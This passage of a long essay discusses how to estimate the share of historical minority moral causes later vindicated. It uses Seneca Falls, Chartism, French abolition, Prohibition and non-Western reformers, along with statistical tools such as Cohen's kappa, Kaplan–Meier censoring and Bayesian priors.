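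The resolutions also leave out much of what the movement wanted. DuBois writes that even in 1860 its main demand was not the vote but economic rights, especially a wife's right to earn, inherit and own property. No resolution mentions property, though the convention's Declaration of Sentiments includes it in a list of grievances that also covers wages, divorce and colleges closed to women. A historian who coded only the resolutions would miss the demands that mattered most to the movement at the time, as would one who scored only its best-known demand, the vote.

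DuBois adds that suffrage, the most famous demand, was the only one not to pass unanimously, and that many in the audience, even Mott, thought it too advanced or morally questionable. Seneca Falls is famous largely because its causes won, so its 91% does not estimate how often conventions of reformers were right.

### Limiting the coder's influence

One person filled in that table, and a coder with different sympathies would have filled it in differently. It helps to write the questions before reading the documents, so that nobody can adjust the definition of a demand to favor a movement they like, and to give every coder the same original texts. The Margaret Sanger Papers Project describes a website that inserted the words "concentration camps" into Sanger's 1932 speech, and other sites copied the altered version as evidence. PolitiFact checked a claim that she had compared Black women to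 weeds and found that she never said it. Her actual words are damaging, but a coder who relied on her opponents' accounts would score demands she never made.

Summaries by Sanger's sympathizers can mislead too. The Papers Project's editors, who defend her against comparisons with Hitler, call her role in eugenics "limited and largely self-serving". The Planned Parenthood affiliate says she willfully ignored the harm her eugenic beliefs caused. Both organizations admire her work on birth control, so that admiration alone doesn't determine how they judge her role in eugenics.

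At least two coders with different politics should score each demand independently. Before scoring, each should rate their sympathy with the movement, perhaps from 1 to 5. Sempere included a question about his own sympathies when he scored the Wikipedia movements. If coders who gave Sanger a 5 endorsed 80% of her demands and coders who gave her a 1 endorsed 30%, the historian should publish both figures. The gap wouldn't prove bias, because some coders may like a movement because its demands were good.

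The usual measure of how well two coders agree is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each endorse half the demands at random, they will agree 50% of the time. If they agree on 80% of the demands, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

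Raw agreement is misleading when almost every answer is the same. Suppose two coders each reject a different one of the eleven Seneca Falls demands. They agree on nine of eleven, or 82%, slightly more than the previous pair. But two coders who each rejected one demand at random would agree 83% of the time on average, so kappa is −0.1. Both coders think the convention was mostly right, but they agree no better than chance about which demand was wrong.

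Kappa measures how much coders agree, not how accurate they are. Two coders with the same prejudices can score a perfect 1, as two eugenicists might have done in 1915. A kappa of 0.6 between coders of differing politics is therefore better evidence of accuracy than 0.9 between like-minded coders. For endorsement, a historian can also compare the coders' answers with opinion polls.

### One way of reasoning, or several

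Judging a movement's demands separately could hide the reasoning they share. If the reasoning that led Garrison to abolition also led him to reject all government, then his being right about slavery is weaker evidence for his method than it seems. Someone who accepts a new movement's first demand may find that the reasons for it also commit them to a second demand they think is terrible.

Garrison is the best example for this objection. He argued that Christians must give up a sin at once, not by degrees, and he applied this to both slavery and war. According to the peace declaration, swords will one day become ploughshares, so making and using weapons "ought now to be abandoned". *Ambivalence, Ambiguity, and Contradiction* (Curry and Goodheart 1982) quotes the historian Lewis Perry's view that some of abolitionism's most basic ideas turned out to have "anarchistic implications". Someone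 who believes that a master may not rule a slave by force might naturally ask why a magistrate may rule a citizen that way.

But most abolitionists didn't draw that conclusion, and Garrison himself told readers that no antislavery society was responsible for his views on peace. Civil War Monitor's *Abolitionists at War* describes how he and other abolitionists who had rejected the government for years supported Lincoln when war came in 1861. Garrison kept his belief in non-resistance while urging the government to free the slaves by military force, and he insisted that the two were consistent. A minority, including the minister Adin Ballou, remained strict pacifists. People could evidently support either demand without the other, so scoring them separately doesn't distort what abolitionists believed.

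Garrison reached his least popular demand by applying his principle to everything, whereas Stanton and Sanger went wrong by making exceptions to theirs. Stanton wrote that government must rest on the equality of all citizens but ranked citizens by sex, education and origin. Sanger wrote that a woman was the best judge of whether to have a child but did not extend this to women she considered unfit.

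According to a summary of Davis's *The Political Thought of Elizabeth Cady Stanton*, Stanton drew on several traditions, including liberalism and "inegalitarian ascriptivism", the idea that birth makes some groups superior. On that account, her good and bad demands had different sources, but she combined them early. The Declaration of Sentiments, which she read aloud in 1848, complains that men had withheld from women rights they gave to "the most ignorant and degraded men", both natives and foreigners. This argument supports a demand nearly everyone now endorses, but it depends on the same contempt as her 1868 article.

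Historians can add a column to their data for the reason a movement gave for each demand. They could then compare, for example, demands based on equal rights with those based on scripture or heredity, and see whether one kind of reason has a better record. They could also test whether being right about one question predicts being right about another. If 30% of all minority demands were later endorsed, but so were 60% of the other demands made by movements that had already been right once, a reformer's record would be worth consulting. Nobody seems to have done this calculation. It would have to include movements that failed entirely as well as famous ones, and leave out the demand that made each movement famous.

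Demands from the same movement are not independent evidence. Five demands from each of 100 movements make 500 entries, but if demands within a movement have a correlation of 0.5, those entries provide about as much evidence as 167 independent cases. The margin of error would then be about 73% wider than for 500 independent cases.

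## How long to wait, and what to do with reversals

The Seneca Falls resolutions score 91% for endorsement today, but a coder in 1850 would have found that most Americans rejected nearly all of the bolder ones. A vindication rate therefore depends on how long after the dissent it is measured. Britain's Chartists are a good test of how much the delay matters, because they published a short list of demands and later governments granted most of them one at a time.

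### Six demands and eighty years

The People's Charter of May 1838 had six points: a vote for every man over 21, secret voting, constituencies of equal size, pay for Members of Parliament, no property qualification for them, and a general election every year. In 1842 its supporters sent Parliament a petition with more than 3.3 million signatures, equal to about one adult in three, according to Chase's *Chartism*. Most industrial workers may well have supported the Charter, but it had very little support in Parliament. The former cabinet minister Thomas Macaulay told the Commons that universal suffrage was "utterly incompatible with the very existence of civilisation".

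The movement then fell apart. Its leaders claimed 5 or even 6 million signatures for the petition of 1848, which turned out to have 2 million. A petition in 1852 drew 12,000. The Chartists' national association held its last convention in 1858, and Chase concludes that they failed to achieve any of their six points. Yet UK Parliament's *The Chartist Legacy* reports that all but one of the demands had been met by 1918. Both are right, because Chase is judging the movement and UK Parliament is judging its demands.

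The last column of the table uses a stricter test for equal constituencies, explained below.

| Year | Demand met | Years since 1838 | Share of demands met | Share on the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | No property qualification for MPs | 20 | 17% | 17% |
| 1872 | Secret ballot | 34 | 33% | 33% |
| 1885 | More equal constituencies | 47 | 50% | 33% |
| 1911 | Pay for MPs | 73 | 67% | 50% |
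| 1918 | Votes for all men | 80 | 83% | 67% |
| 2024 | Constituencies close to a fixed size | 186 | 83% | 83% |

Several of these dates are debatable. The redistribution of 1885 cut the ratio between the largest and smallest electorates from 250:1 to 8:1 (Roberts, *Electoral reform dilemmas*), but the gaps soon grew again, and Britain had no permanent boundary commission until 1944. For the 2024 election, every constituency except five island seats had to be within 5% of a quota of 73,393 voters, according to SPICe Spotlight (2024), a blog by the Scottish Parliament's researchers. Under the stricter test, vindication came only with that rule.

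The secret ballot rested on a temporary law for 46 years, until the *Representation of the People Act* (1918) made it permanent. The same act barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years after the war. The date when MPs were first paid is more certain. A minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 27 February 1957 vol 565 c189W* (1957) traces the first salary, £400 a year, to a Commons resolution of 10 August 1911, although UK Parliament wrongly credits the Parliament Act of that year.

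Votes for men also came in stages. UK Parliament estimates that about 40% of men still had no vote after the reforms of the 1880s. A coder who gave partial credit for the other 60% would count 3.6 of the Charter's 6 demands as met in 1885, for a score of 60% instead of 50%.

The starting year is a choice too. Chase points out that radicals had made all six demands before 1838. Reformers in 1819 already wanted the ballot, annual parliaments and universal suffrage, according to the teaching sheet *When Were the Aims Achieved?* (Peterloo 1819, 2019). The secret ballot came in 1872, 34 years after 1838 and 53 years after 1819, so with a 50-year horizon it succeeds if the count starts in 1838 but not if it starts in 1819.

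Annual elections have failed at every horizon so far. The London Working Men's Association defended them in *The People's Charter*, arguing that nobody could afford to bribe a constituency every year and that members elected for only a year could not betray their voters. Chase thinks they are no more likely now than in 1838. He also thinks they were as important to the Chartists as votes for all men, because they would have made MPs delegates who took instructions from their constituents. A Chartist who cared most about that might not accept 83% as a fair score.

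Giving every cause the same number of years is better than judging them all today, since older causes have had longer to succeed. Of the Charter's demands, 50% had been met after 50 years and 83% after 100. No single horizon is correct, and if Goldstone is right that national crises decide when groups win, moving the horizon by a few years can matter a great deal. A historian can avoid choosing by reporting the share of causes that had succeeded after 25, 50 and 100 years.

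### Prohibition and the two French abolitions

The Chartists' gains have lasted, but other causes won and then lost. On 4 February 1794, France's National Convention heard a report from three delegates from Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) and promptly voted to abolish slavery in all the colonies. CHNM's *Decree of the National Convention of 4 February 1794* adds that the decree helped win rebellious slaves over to the French side against Britain and Spain. Napoleon's government restored slavery from 1802. France abolished it again on 27 April 1848, making nearly 250,000 people citizens, according to BnF's *The abolition of slavery. 1848*.

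The outcome also varied by colony. According to Portail Esclavage Réunion's *The abolition of slavery and the case of Reunion Island*, Réunion experienced only the second abolition. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804, so slavery never returned there. A historian judging in 1810 would have counted abolition as a success in Haiti and a failure in Guadeloupe.

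American prohibition went through several reversals. *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924* counts thirteen states and territories that banned alcohol between 1851 and 1855, but by 1880 only three of those bans were in force. In 1906 only three states were dry, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that voters had tried prohibition and rejected it. A new wave of bans began the next year. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment on 16 January 1919, and it took effect a year later. In 1933 it became the only amendment ever repealed, as Blackerby notes.

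| Year of judgment | End slavery in the French colonies | Ban alcohol throughout the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | success | no national campaign yet |
| 1810 | failure | no national campaign yet |
| 1850 | success | failure |
| 1920 | success | success |
| 1934 | success | failure |
| 2026 | success | failure |

In the table of eleven demands, a demand counted as adopted if it was ever adopted, so both of these causes count as successes. If we judged them only by the law in force at the time of assessment, just one would, but French abolition would have been classed as a failure for 46 years.

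A third option is to measure the percentage of years a reform has been in force since it was first adopted. For French abolition the figure is now 80% (186 of 232 years), and for Prohibition it is about 13% (14 of 107). But at the start of 1848, abolition had been in force for only 8 of the previous 54 years, or 15%, which is close to Prohibition's figure today. A long reversal therefore can't by itself show that a cause is finished, or that it was wrong.

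A historian could also require a reform to last, say, 25 years before it counts. That would exclude Prohibition and count the second French abolition of slavery from 1873. It would also admit compulsory sterilization, since Indiana kept its second sterilization law for more than 40 years. Requiring a reform to last is a better test of adoption, but it doesn't measure whether people later approved of it. The simplest solution is to record every date on which a cause gained or lost ground, so that others can apply their own rule to the same data.

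### Causes that are still unfinished

A campaign that began in 2000 has had only 26 years to succeed. Twenty-six years after the Charter, Parliament had met one of its six demands. Counting the new campaign as a failure would therefore be premature, but leaving out recent campaigns that haven't yet succeeded, while keeping those that have, would bias the rate upward.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know those patients survived until the end of the study, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such cases censored. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method of 1958, includes each case for as long as it was observed. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains the calculation for patients, and *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* shows that the method also works for events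 other than death. For moral causes, the event is success, and "surviving" means not having succeeded yet.

Each time a cause succeeds, the historian works out what fraction of the causes still under observation did not succeed at that point, then multiplies these fractions together:

share not yet successful = product of (1 − successes / causes still under observation)

Suppose a historian studies ten causes. Two succeed before year 50. Four others reach year 50 without succeeding, but they are too recent to follow further. Of the remaining four, one succeeds later and three do not succeed during the period studied.

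The naive rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%, but it counts the four recent causes as failures. To correct it, the historian starts with the 8 of 10 causes that had not succeeded by year 50. Of the 4 that were followed longer, 3 still did not succeed. The share not yet successful is 8/10 × 3/4 = 60%, so the estimated success rate is 40%. One of the four older causes still unsuccessful at year 50 later succeeded, so we should expect one of the four recent ones to do the same, which makes four successes out of ten.

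Dropping the recent causes altogether would give 3 out of 6, or 50%. This is too high because it leaves out four causes that had already gone 50 years without success.

The correction assumes that the four recent causes have the same chances after year 50 as the four older ones. If none of the recent causes ever succeeds, the rate will be 30%, and if all of them do, it will be 70%. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate for the later period is based on four causes, and the corrected rate of 40% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

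*General Internet service assessment by latency including partial measurements*, which applies the method to internet delays, describes two relevant conditions. The end of observation must be unrelated to the outcome, and cases that started at different times must have the same prospects. Moral causes could easily violate the second condition. Campaigners today can reach millions of people in a day, but they may also be seeking harder changes, if earlier reformers won the easier ones.

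The first condition usually holds when observation stops only because we have reached the present. It fails when historians lose track of a cause because its supporters stopped leaving records, since such causes have usually failed. Suppose the four recent causes in the example had instead disappeared from the records in year 50. If all four had failed, the naive 30% would be right and the corrected 40% would be wrong. Historians should therefore use the method for recent causes and try to find out what happened to those that disappeared.

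A cause can also succeed after its organization ends. A study that stopped following the Charter when the Chartists stopped meeting in 1858 would miss the four demands that were met later. Reversals need an extra rule because the basic method stops following a case after its first success. It would record French abolition as a success in 1794 and miss the restoration of slavery in 1802. Counting only the start of a lasting reform would avoid this, but the newest reforms would take longer to score.

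### Whether any verdict is final

One could argue that every vindication is provisional, and that no rate based on present verdicts means much, because our descendants may reverse our verdicts. In 1810 a French planter could have called abolition a failed experiment, and in 1925 a supporter of Prohibition could have pointed to its place in the Constitution, but later generations reversed both verdicts.

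The first half of that argument is hard to deny, but the second half doesn't follow. Suppose present opinion endorses 30% of past minority causes, and future opinion will reverse one in ten of these verdicts, favorable and unfavorable alike. The rate would then be 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). If future opinion reversed four in ten, the rate would be 46%. These figures measure later endorsement rather than correctness, because judging the past by present values is circular. Still, a rate calculated now would be useless as a forecast of later opinion only if we expected many reversals.

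Long stability is one reason to trust some verdicts more than others. The secret ballot has lasted since 1872, and History Today's *On the Ballot* (2022) notes that the basic principles of that year's act still govern British voting. But a single law provides limited evidence. If the yearly chance of repeal were constant, 154 years without repeal would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances above about 1.9% a year. At that rate, repeal in the next century would still be 86% likely.

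Stability is also a poor sign of correctness. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, much longer than any law against it, and its defenders could cite that long history to argue that it was right, as James Jackson did in Congress.

Agreement among societies is better evidence when they reach it independently. Suppose each society judges a question correctly 80% of the time, and we start with even odds on the answer. One society's verdict raises the odds to 4 to 1. Three independent verdicts that agree raise them to 64 to 1, but if two of the societies copied the third, the odds stay at 4 to 1. France's second abolition came 15 years after Britain's, and the reformers of the two countries knew one another's arguments, so it was at best partly independent. Early Chinese restrictions on slavery would be more useful evidence because they owed nothing to European reformers.

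A verdict also deserves more trust if it has survived open challenge. The secret ballot, for example, had able critics who were free to publish. John Stuart Mill and the former prime minister Lord John Russell both opposed it because they thought people should conduct public affairs in the open, according to Journal of Liberal History's *The Ballot Act receives the Royal Assent*. Macaulay, who objected to universal suffrage, predicted that "famine and pestilence" would follow, which more than a century of experience has refuted. By contrast, enslaved people in South Carolina could not publish their objections to slavery, so its long acceptance there is little evidence that it could have withstood criticism from the people who knew it best.

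Critics can challenge a reform long after it is adopted. In *Paying British MPs Has Proved an Utter Failure* (2011), written after a scandal over MPs' expenses, the historian Dominic Sandbrook attacked the payment of MPs a hundred years after it began. Britain still pays its MPs, but someone who scores the demand for paid MPs by public endorsement would need a poll to know whether voters agree with Sandbrook.

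The verdict against Prohibition has been stable but is less secure than the verdict against slavery. From 1936 to 1942, about two in three Americans told Gallup they would vote against bringing it back, and in 1945 only 32% wanted a "dry" country. Even so, in 1938 and 1939, between 38% and 43% thought young people would be better off under it. Many people reject Prohibition because they believe Americans simply kept drinking, but Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that scholars' findings differ widely from that belief.

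*Americans Are (Still) Drinking Less than Ever Before* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that only 54% of American adults said in July 2026 that they drink, matching the lowest figure since Gallup first asked in 1939. According to Gallup's *Alcohol Drinking*, a majority now think even moderate drinking is unhealthy. People can believe that without wanting a ban, and someone who values personal freedom could reject Prohibition even if it had cut drinking sharply. So a historian who scored the temperance movement's two demands separately would find that its call to drink less is gaining support, while its demand for a national ban has been a failure since 1933.

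## The Western bias of the known cases

National prohibition of alcohol is a repudiated cause in the United States, which repealed it in 1933. But Saudi Arabia bans alcohol for nearly everyone, and Gujarat, an Indian state of roughly 70 million people, has prohibited it since its formation in 1960. Calling prohibition a repudiated cause without naming a country assumes that American opinion is universal. Scholars can easily make this mistake because most of the cases and datasets they use come from the United States and Britain.

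### Where the cases come from

The 53 protest groups in Gamson's study, which Fuller summarizes, were all American. The million petitions went to the British Parliament and the 11,000 proposed amendments to the US Congress. At least 43 of the 54 movements in the articles that Amenta and colleagues reviewed were American too. Chenoweth and Stephan's campaigns come from all over the world, but they aimed to change who governed. Of the eleven demands in the table comparing adoption, endorsement and correctness, only the demand to end foot-binding concerned a country other than the United States.

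Poulson, Caswell and Gray (2014), in *Isomorphism, Institutional Parochialism, and the Study of Social Movements*, measured the regional imbalance in two specialist journals that describe themselves as international. Of the 299 articles from 2002 to 2010 that discussed a particular region, 40% covered the United States or Canada and 37% covered Western Europe, Australia or New Zealand. Asia appeared in 10% and Africa in 6%. Even these figures overstate the attention Asia and Africa received, because a few paragraphs were enough for a region to count. An article about an online campaign against Nike counted as a study of Mexico because it briefly mentioned a strike there. The *American Sociological Review*, a leading general journal, was much narrower, with 1,589 articles about the United States alone and six about countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1952 and 2008.

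Poulson and colleagues also found that at most 18 of 303 articles dealt with conservative citizens' movements. They suspect that scholars, who are mostly liberal, prefer to study movements they agree with, though there may also be fewer conservative movements to study. If scholars do avoid movements they dislike, they will leave out many causes that they and their readers would judge wrong.

Philosophers of moral progress draw on a similar set of cases. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, list the historical examples behind Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's prominent theory: the abolition of chattel slavery, the decline of anti-Black racism and of homophobia, gains in gender equality, and campaigns to have animals' interests taken into account. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, notes that Rahel Jaeggi takes nearly all her examples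 of progress from Western liberal societies and mentions the recent women's uprising in Iran only in passing. Jaeggi (2025), in *Précis*, explains that she limits one list of reforms to Europe because self-criticism should come first. She adds that things look no better elsewhere, but gives no cases.

Foot-binding seems to be the one non-Western case that this literature regularly discusses. It is among the opening examples in *Moral progress*, a 2021 survey article by the philosopher Hanno Sauer and three colleagues.

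### The argument over Eurocentrism

The best-known criticism concerns moral standards more than samples. In *The End of Progress* (2016), the philosopher Amy Allen criticized leading members of the Frankfurt School, a German tradition of social criticism, for basing their standards on a story in which history leads up to modern European institutions. Anyone who judges other societies by such standards will find them behind. Jaeggi, borrowing a phrase from the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, says this puts them in the "waiting room of history".

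Allen wants people to keep their moral norms but accept that encounters with other ways of life could show those norms to be mistaken. She told Striewski (2026), in *Problematising Genealogy is to History what Psychoanalysis is to the Practical Self-Relation*, that some critics had rightly faulted her book for treating decolonization as a matter of ideas, when it also requires material change, and for engaging too little with decolonial thinkers.

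A reviewer of *The End of Progress* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replied that if we can define a moral ideal without relying on what history has achieved, we can measure past changes against it. Jaeggi's solution is to judge how a society changes rather than where it ends up. On her account, a society makes progress when it learns from its crises, and different societies can learn different things.

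Fuerstein doubts that this avoids the problem. Opponents of immigration in Germany or the United States also say they have learned from experience, and to show that they haven't, Jaeggi would need moral views about immigration. Any theory definite enough to imply that gender hierarchy is wrong in Sweden will also imply that it is wrong in Pakistan, and Western countries will usually rank higher under it. Of the 20 countries with the least gender inequality on the United Nations' index, 16 are Western.

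In *Trust the Process*, Sauer (2025) accepts such comparisons. He points out that adults read better than second-graders, and that saying so does not justify invading a school. He also argues that cultures disagree about morality less than people think, since usually only small elites approved of practices such as slavery.

Sauer is right that a moral comparison doesn't justify conquest. But even if a historian is justified in calling every case on a list progress, the list can still be unrepresentative. Sauer, for example, says he knows of no society that gave up slavery and then wanted it back, but France restored it in 1802, and a Chinese emperor had allowed the slave trade to resume about 1,800 years earlier.

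### Five cases from Asia and North Africa

In AD 9 Wang Mang, an official who had just taken the Chinese throne from the Han dynasty, banned the buying and selling of slaves. His edict condemned markets that penned people like oxen and horses, on the grounds that humans were the noblest of living things, but it did not free people who were already enslaved. So many people broke the ban, and landowners resented his reforms so much, that he withdrew it in AD 12. Rebels killed him in AD 23, and later Chinese historians mostly treated him as a usurper. China abolished slavery in law in 1910, though the practice continued for decades.

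*The Enlightenment's Cynical Critics* (Quillette, 2018) claims that before the Enlightenment people restricted slavery, but nobody said that no human being should own another. Wang Mang's ban fits that claim, since it covered only the slave trade. But Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, attacked slave-owning itself, asking what price anyone could put on the image of God.

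Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, the shogun who ruled Japan from 1680 to 1709, issued many edicts demanding compassion for living things. They protected dogs, horses and other animals, as well as abandoned infants and sick travelers. Officials exiled or executed some people who killed animals, and townspeople had to pay for kennels that held tens of thousands of stray dogs. His subjects mocked him as the "dog shogun". He asked his successor to keep the edicts, but the new shogun dropped most of the animal laws soon after Tsunayoshi died. The protections for infants and travelers survived. Japan passed a general law on the protection of animals in 1973.

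The campaign against foot-binding in China began several times. The imperial court banned the practice in 1664 and gave up four years later. A British missionary founded a society against it in the port of Xiamen in the 1870s, and Kang Youwei started his own near Guangzhou in the 1880s. Parents mainly worried that a daughter with natural feet would never find a husband, so members of these societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The new republic banned foot-binding in 1912. A 1929 survey of Dingxian, a rural county in northern China, found that 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet, compared with none of the girls born after 1919. In places like this, foot-binding had spread far beyond the small elites that Sauer thinks usually approved of such practices.

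In India, Jyotirao Phule, who came from a caste of gardeners, opened a school for girls in 1848 and founded a society against caste and priestly privilege in 1873. Orthodox neighbors were so hostile that his father made him leave home. B. R. Ambedkar, born into a caste that Hindus treated as "untouchable", went further in 1936. He wrote a speech calling for the destruction of caste itself, and the Hindu reformers who had invited him to give it cancelled the event. He later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, which abolished untouchability in 1950 but not caste. Public opinion has also turned against untouchability, at least in principle, but not against caste. When the Pew Research Center surveyed Indians in 2019 and 2020, 64% said it was very important to stop women in their community from marrying into other castes.

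In 1930 the Tunisian writer Tahar Haddad published a book arguing that Islam allowed people to end polygamy, educate girls and let courts decide divorces. Scholars at the Zaytuna, the Islamic university in Tunis where he had trained, condemned the book, and he lost the right to work as a notary. He died in 1935, aged 36. In 1956, a few months after independence, Tunisia banned polygamy and required divorces to go through the courts. Haddad had also argued that Islam did not rule out equal inheritance for women, but a bill to introduce it, proposed by Tunisia's president in 2018, never became law.

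All five causes eventually achieved at least part of their aims. But their advocates are famous in their own countries, and rulers and winners are more likely to become famous. Wang Mang and Tsunayoshi would not appear on a list of protest movements, even though most of their subjects seem to have rejected their views.

### How the bias changes a rate

Omitting failures raises the estimated vindication rate, and omitting successes lowers it. Suppose 100 causes arose in the West and 10 succeeded, while 400 arose elsewhere and 20 succeeded. The true rate is 6% (30 of 500), but even a complete list of Western causes would give 10%.

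Suppose that books in English mention 30% of the non-Western successes and 3% of the failures. A historian who reads them will add 6 successes and 11 failures to the Western list, and the rate will rise to 14% (16 of 117). Adding a few celebrated cases from Asia and Africa would therefore make the estimate less accurate, even though the list would look more representative. The estimate could instead be too low if causes outside the West succeeded more often and English-speaking historians missed most of those successes. Nobody has the data to tell whether it is too high or too low.

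Historians can also credit a local reform to Western influence. Dropping the reform from the list because the idea came from abroad lowers the rate of vindication for non-Western minorities, and counting it as another victory for the Western movement improves that movement's record. Western ideas that failed abroad affect the estimates much less because few people remember them.

Rehren and Blunden, writing about moral reasoning, give three conditions for inferring causes from history. The supposed cause must accompany the effect, it must come before the effect, and no third factor can explain both. The claim that the West ended foot-binding meets these conditions only in part. The missionary society came before Kang's, but the imperial ban came two centuries before either. Phule dedicated his book *Slavery* (1873) to the Americans who had fought to free the slaves, so he clearly drew on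 their example, but the Indian poet Kabir had already mocked caste in the fifteenth century.

A borrowed idea can still be a minority view. Phule's neighbors rejected his opinions regardless of where he got them, so a historian should count his cause. Borrowing matters more to someone who treats agreement between societies as evidence that a view is correct.

Treating Western opinion as "later opinion" can raise or lower the vindication rate. A Western coder would probably mark the end of caste as endorsed, which raises the rate because most Indians want to keep caste's marriage rules. The same coder would mark a ban on alcohol as rejected, which lowers the rate if the campaign took place in Gujarat. For causes that began in the West, using Western opinion mostly raises the rate, because their victories shaped that opinion.

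### When regions disagree

Tunisia bans polygamy, while Egypt and Algeria permit it with conditions, so whether the demand to end polygamy counts as vindicated depends on the country. Haddad wrote about Tunisian law and families, so Tunisia is the natural place to judge his cause, and it succeeded there. It is harder to choose where to judge demands addressed to everyone, such as the abolition of slavery.

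A worldwide average can hide disagreement between regions. Suppose 80% of people endorse a demand in a region of 300 million, and 20% endorse it in a region of 1.4 billion. The demand has won in the first region and lost in the second. By headcount it has lost overall, because 520 million of the 1.7 billion people, or 31%, endorse it. Giving the two regions equal weight yields 50%, which leaves it undecided. Reporting each region's result and population is more informative.

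If two regions give opposite answers to the same moral question, at least one is wrong, unless moral truth varies from place to place. But the regions may be facing different questions. A ban on alcohol might be right where nearly everyone has a religious objection to drinking and wrong where few people do. Fuerstein defends a view, based on the work of the philosopher John Dewey, that allows the right answer to vary with circumstances. Societies can reasonably divide family work in different ways, but none can be right to treat women as their husbands' property.

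A regional majority can also hide disagreement within the region. A poll on polygamy should report women's answers separately from men's and, if possible, separate out the answers of women in polygamous marriages.

### What a better sample would need

The most useful step would be to find lists in other languages that people compiled before they knew the outcomes. Japan's government received thousands of written petitions in the 1870s and 1880s, and many survive in published collections. From the 1860s onward, British officials in India regularly summarized Indian-language newspapers in English. They selected items that mattered to the colonial government, so the summaries probably cover political complaints better than disputes within a caste or a household.

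A better sample would also need coders who know the regions it covers. In the study by Poulson and colleagues, at least 50 of the 111 authors who wrote about non-Western movements had a personal connection to the region. Coverage of a region therefore depends heavily on who becomes a researcher.

Local coders would not automatically remove the bias. Allen remarks that scholars in Brazil first took up critical theory in a rather Eurocentric way, which students and younger scholars have only recently begun to challenge. *Social movement thinking beyond the core* (2017), an editorial, argues that pressure to publish in English has steered academics in former colonies toward work that is acceptable in the United States and Britain. Including historians who publish mainly in local languages would help. So would having more than one coder for each country, since a Brahmin and a Dalit (a member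 of a formerly "untouchable" caste), for example, might well disagree about whether untouchability has ended.

Finally, the historian has to combine the regions' success rates, weighting each by the region's share of all causes. If 20% of causes arose in the West and succeeded 10% of the time, and the other 80% succeeded 5% of the time, the overall rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. This works even if the historian samples the same number of causes from each region, but only if the shares are accurate. Nobody has counted how many moral causes arose in China, India or West Africa in any century, so for now it would be safer to publish separate rates for each region.

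## From a historical rate to a prior probability

Someone deciding how seriously to take an unpopular cause needs a prior before weighing its arguments, but there is no good count of moral causes to supply one. A LessWrong user scored 28 social movements from Wikipedia's list. This sample is a poor substitute, but it is enough to show how to turn a count into a prior and where the difficulties arise.

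### From 28 movements to a percentage

The coder recorded one total victory, for women's suffrage, so the obvious estimate is 1 in 28, or 3.6%. If the coder had found no victories, the same method would have given a probability of zero, which no argument could raise. Beck warns forecasters that a base rate of 0% is rarely sensible and says they should allow for a prior over the rate itself.

The simplest way to do this is to treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first, then check how well each one predicts the data. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 28 would contain exactly one victory about 35% of the time. If it were 20%, that would happen only 1.4% of the time, so the sample favors 5% over 20% by about 26 to 1. Averaging all the possible rates, weighted by how well they predict the sample, gives Laplace's rule of succession:

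estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

For one success in 28, this is 2/30, or about 7%. Also counting the eight movements the coder scored as major successes gives 10/30, or 33%. Adding the eight partial successes gives 18/30, or 60%. The last column shows what the estimates would be with ten times as many movements in the same proportions.

| What counts as success | Successes | Estimate from 28 movements | Estimate from 280 movements |
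|---|---|---|---|
| Total victory | 1 of 28 | 7% | 4% |
| Total victory or major success | 9 of 28 | 33% | 32% |
| Any success, including partial | 17 of 28 | 60% | 61% |

The estimate depends far more on how success is defined than on how many movements are scored, so scoring more movements could not settle whether the rate is 7% or 33%.

All of these figures use a movement's success as a proxy for whether it was right. The nine total and major successes include both abortion movements, whose demands conflict. Removing one of them lowers the estimate to 9/30, or 30%. The nine also include anti-capitalism and the campaign against nuclear power, and a reader who thinks both were mistaken would lower it further to 7/30, or 23%. Other readers would add movements. For example, the coder gave one of the lowest scores to a campaign against a dam in India because the dam was built, which is not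 evidence that the campaigners were wrong. Correcting for fallible hindsight could also move the figure in either direction.

### What a good argument adds

Bayes' rule says how much to change a prior when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the cause is right / chance of it if the cause is wrong)

The second factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a cause's argument is ten times more likely to look this good if the cause is right than if it is wrong. A prior of 7%, or odds of 1 to 14, then becomes odds of 10 to 14, or about 42%. A prior of 33%, or odds of 1 to 2, becomes odds of 10 to 2, or about 83%.

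| Likelihood ratio of the argument | Starting from 7% | Starting from 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 7% | 33% |
| 2 | 13% | 50% |
| 3 | 18% | 60% |
| 10 | 42% | 83% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% |

Starting from the lower prior, even the argument that raises the odds tenfold leaves the cause more likely wrong than right, whereas an argument that doubles the odds is enough to bring the higher prior to even odds.

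### Persuasive arguments for bad causes

A likelihood ratio of ten is high for a moral argument. Even if every correct cause had an argument this good, no more than one incorrect cause in ten could have one. A reader who judges moral arguments correctly 80% of the time, whether the cause is right or wrong, gets a ratio of only 4 from a favorable judgment (0.8/0.2). At 60% accuracy the ratio is 1.5, which raises a prior of 7% to about 10%. A ratio of ten requires about 91% accuracy.

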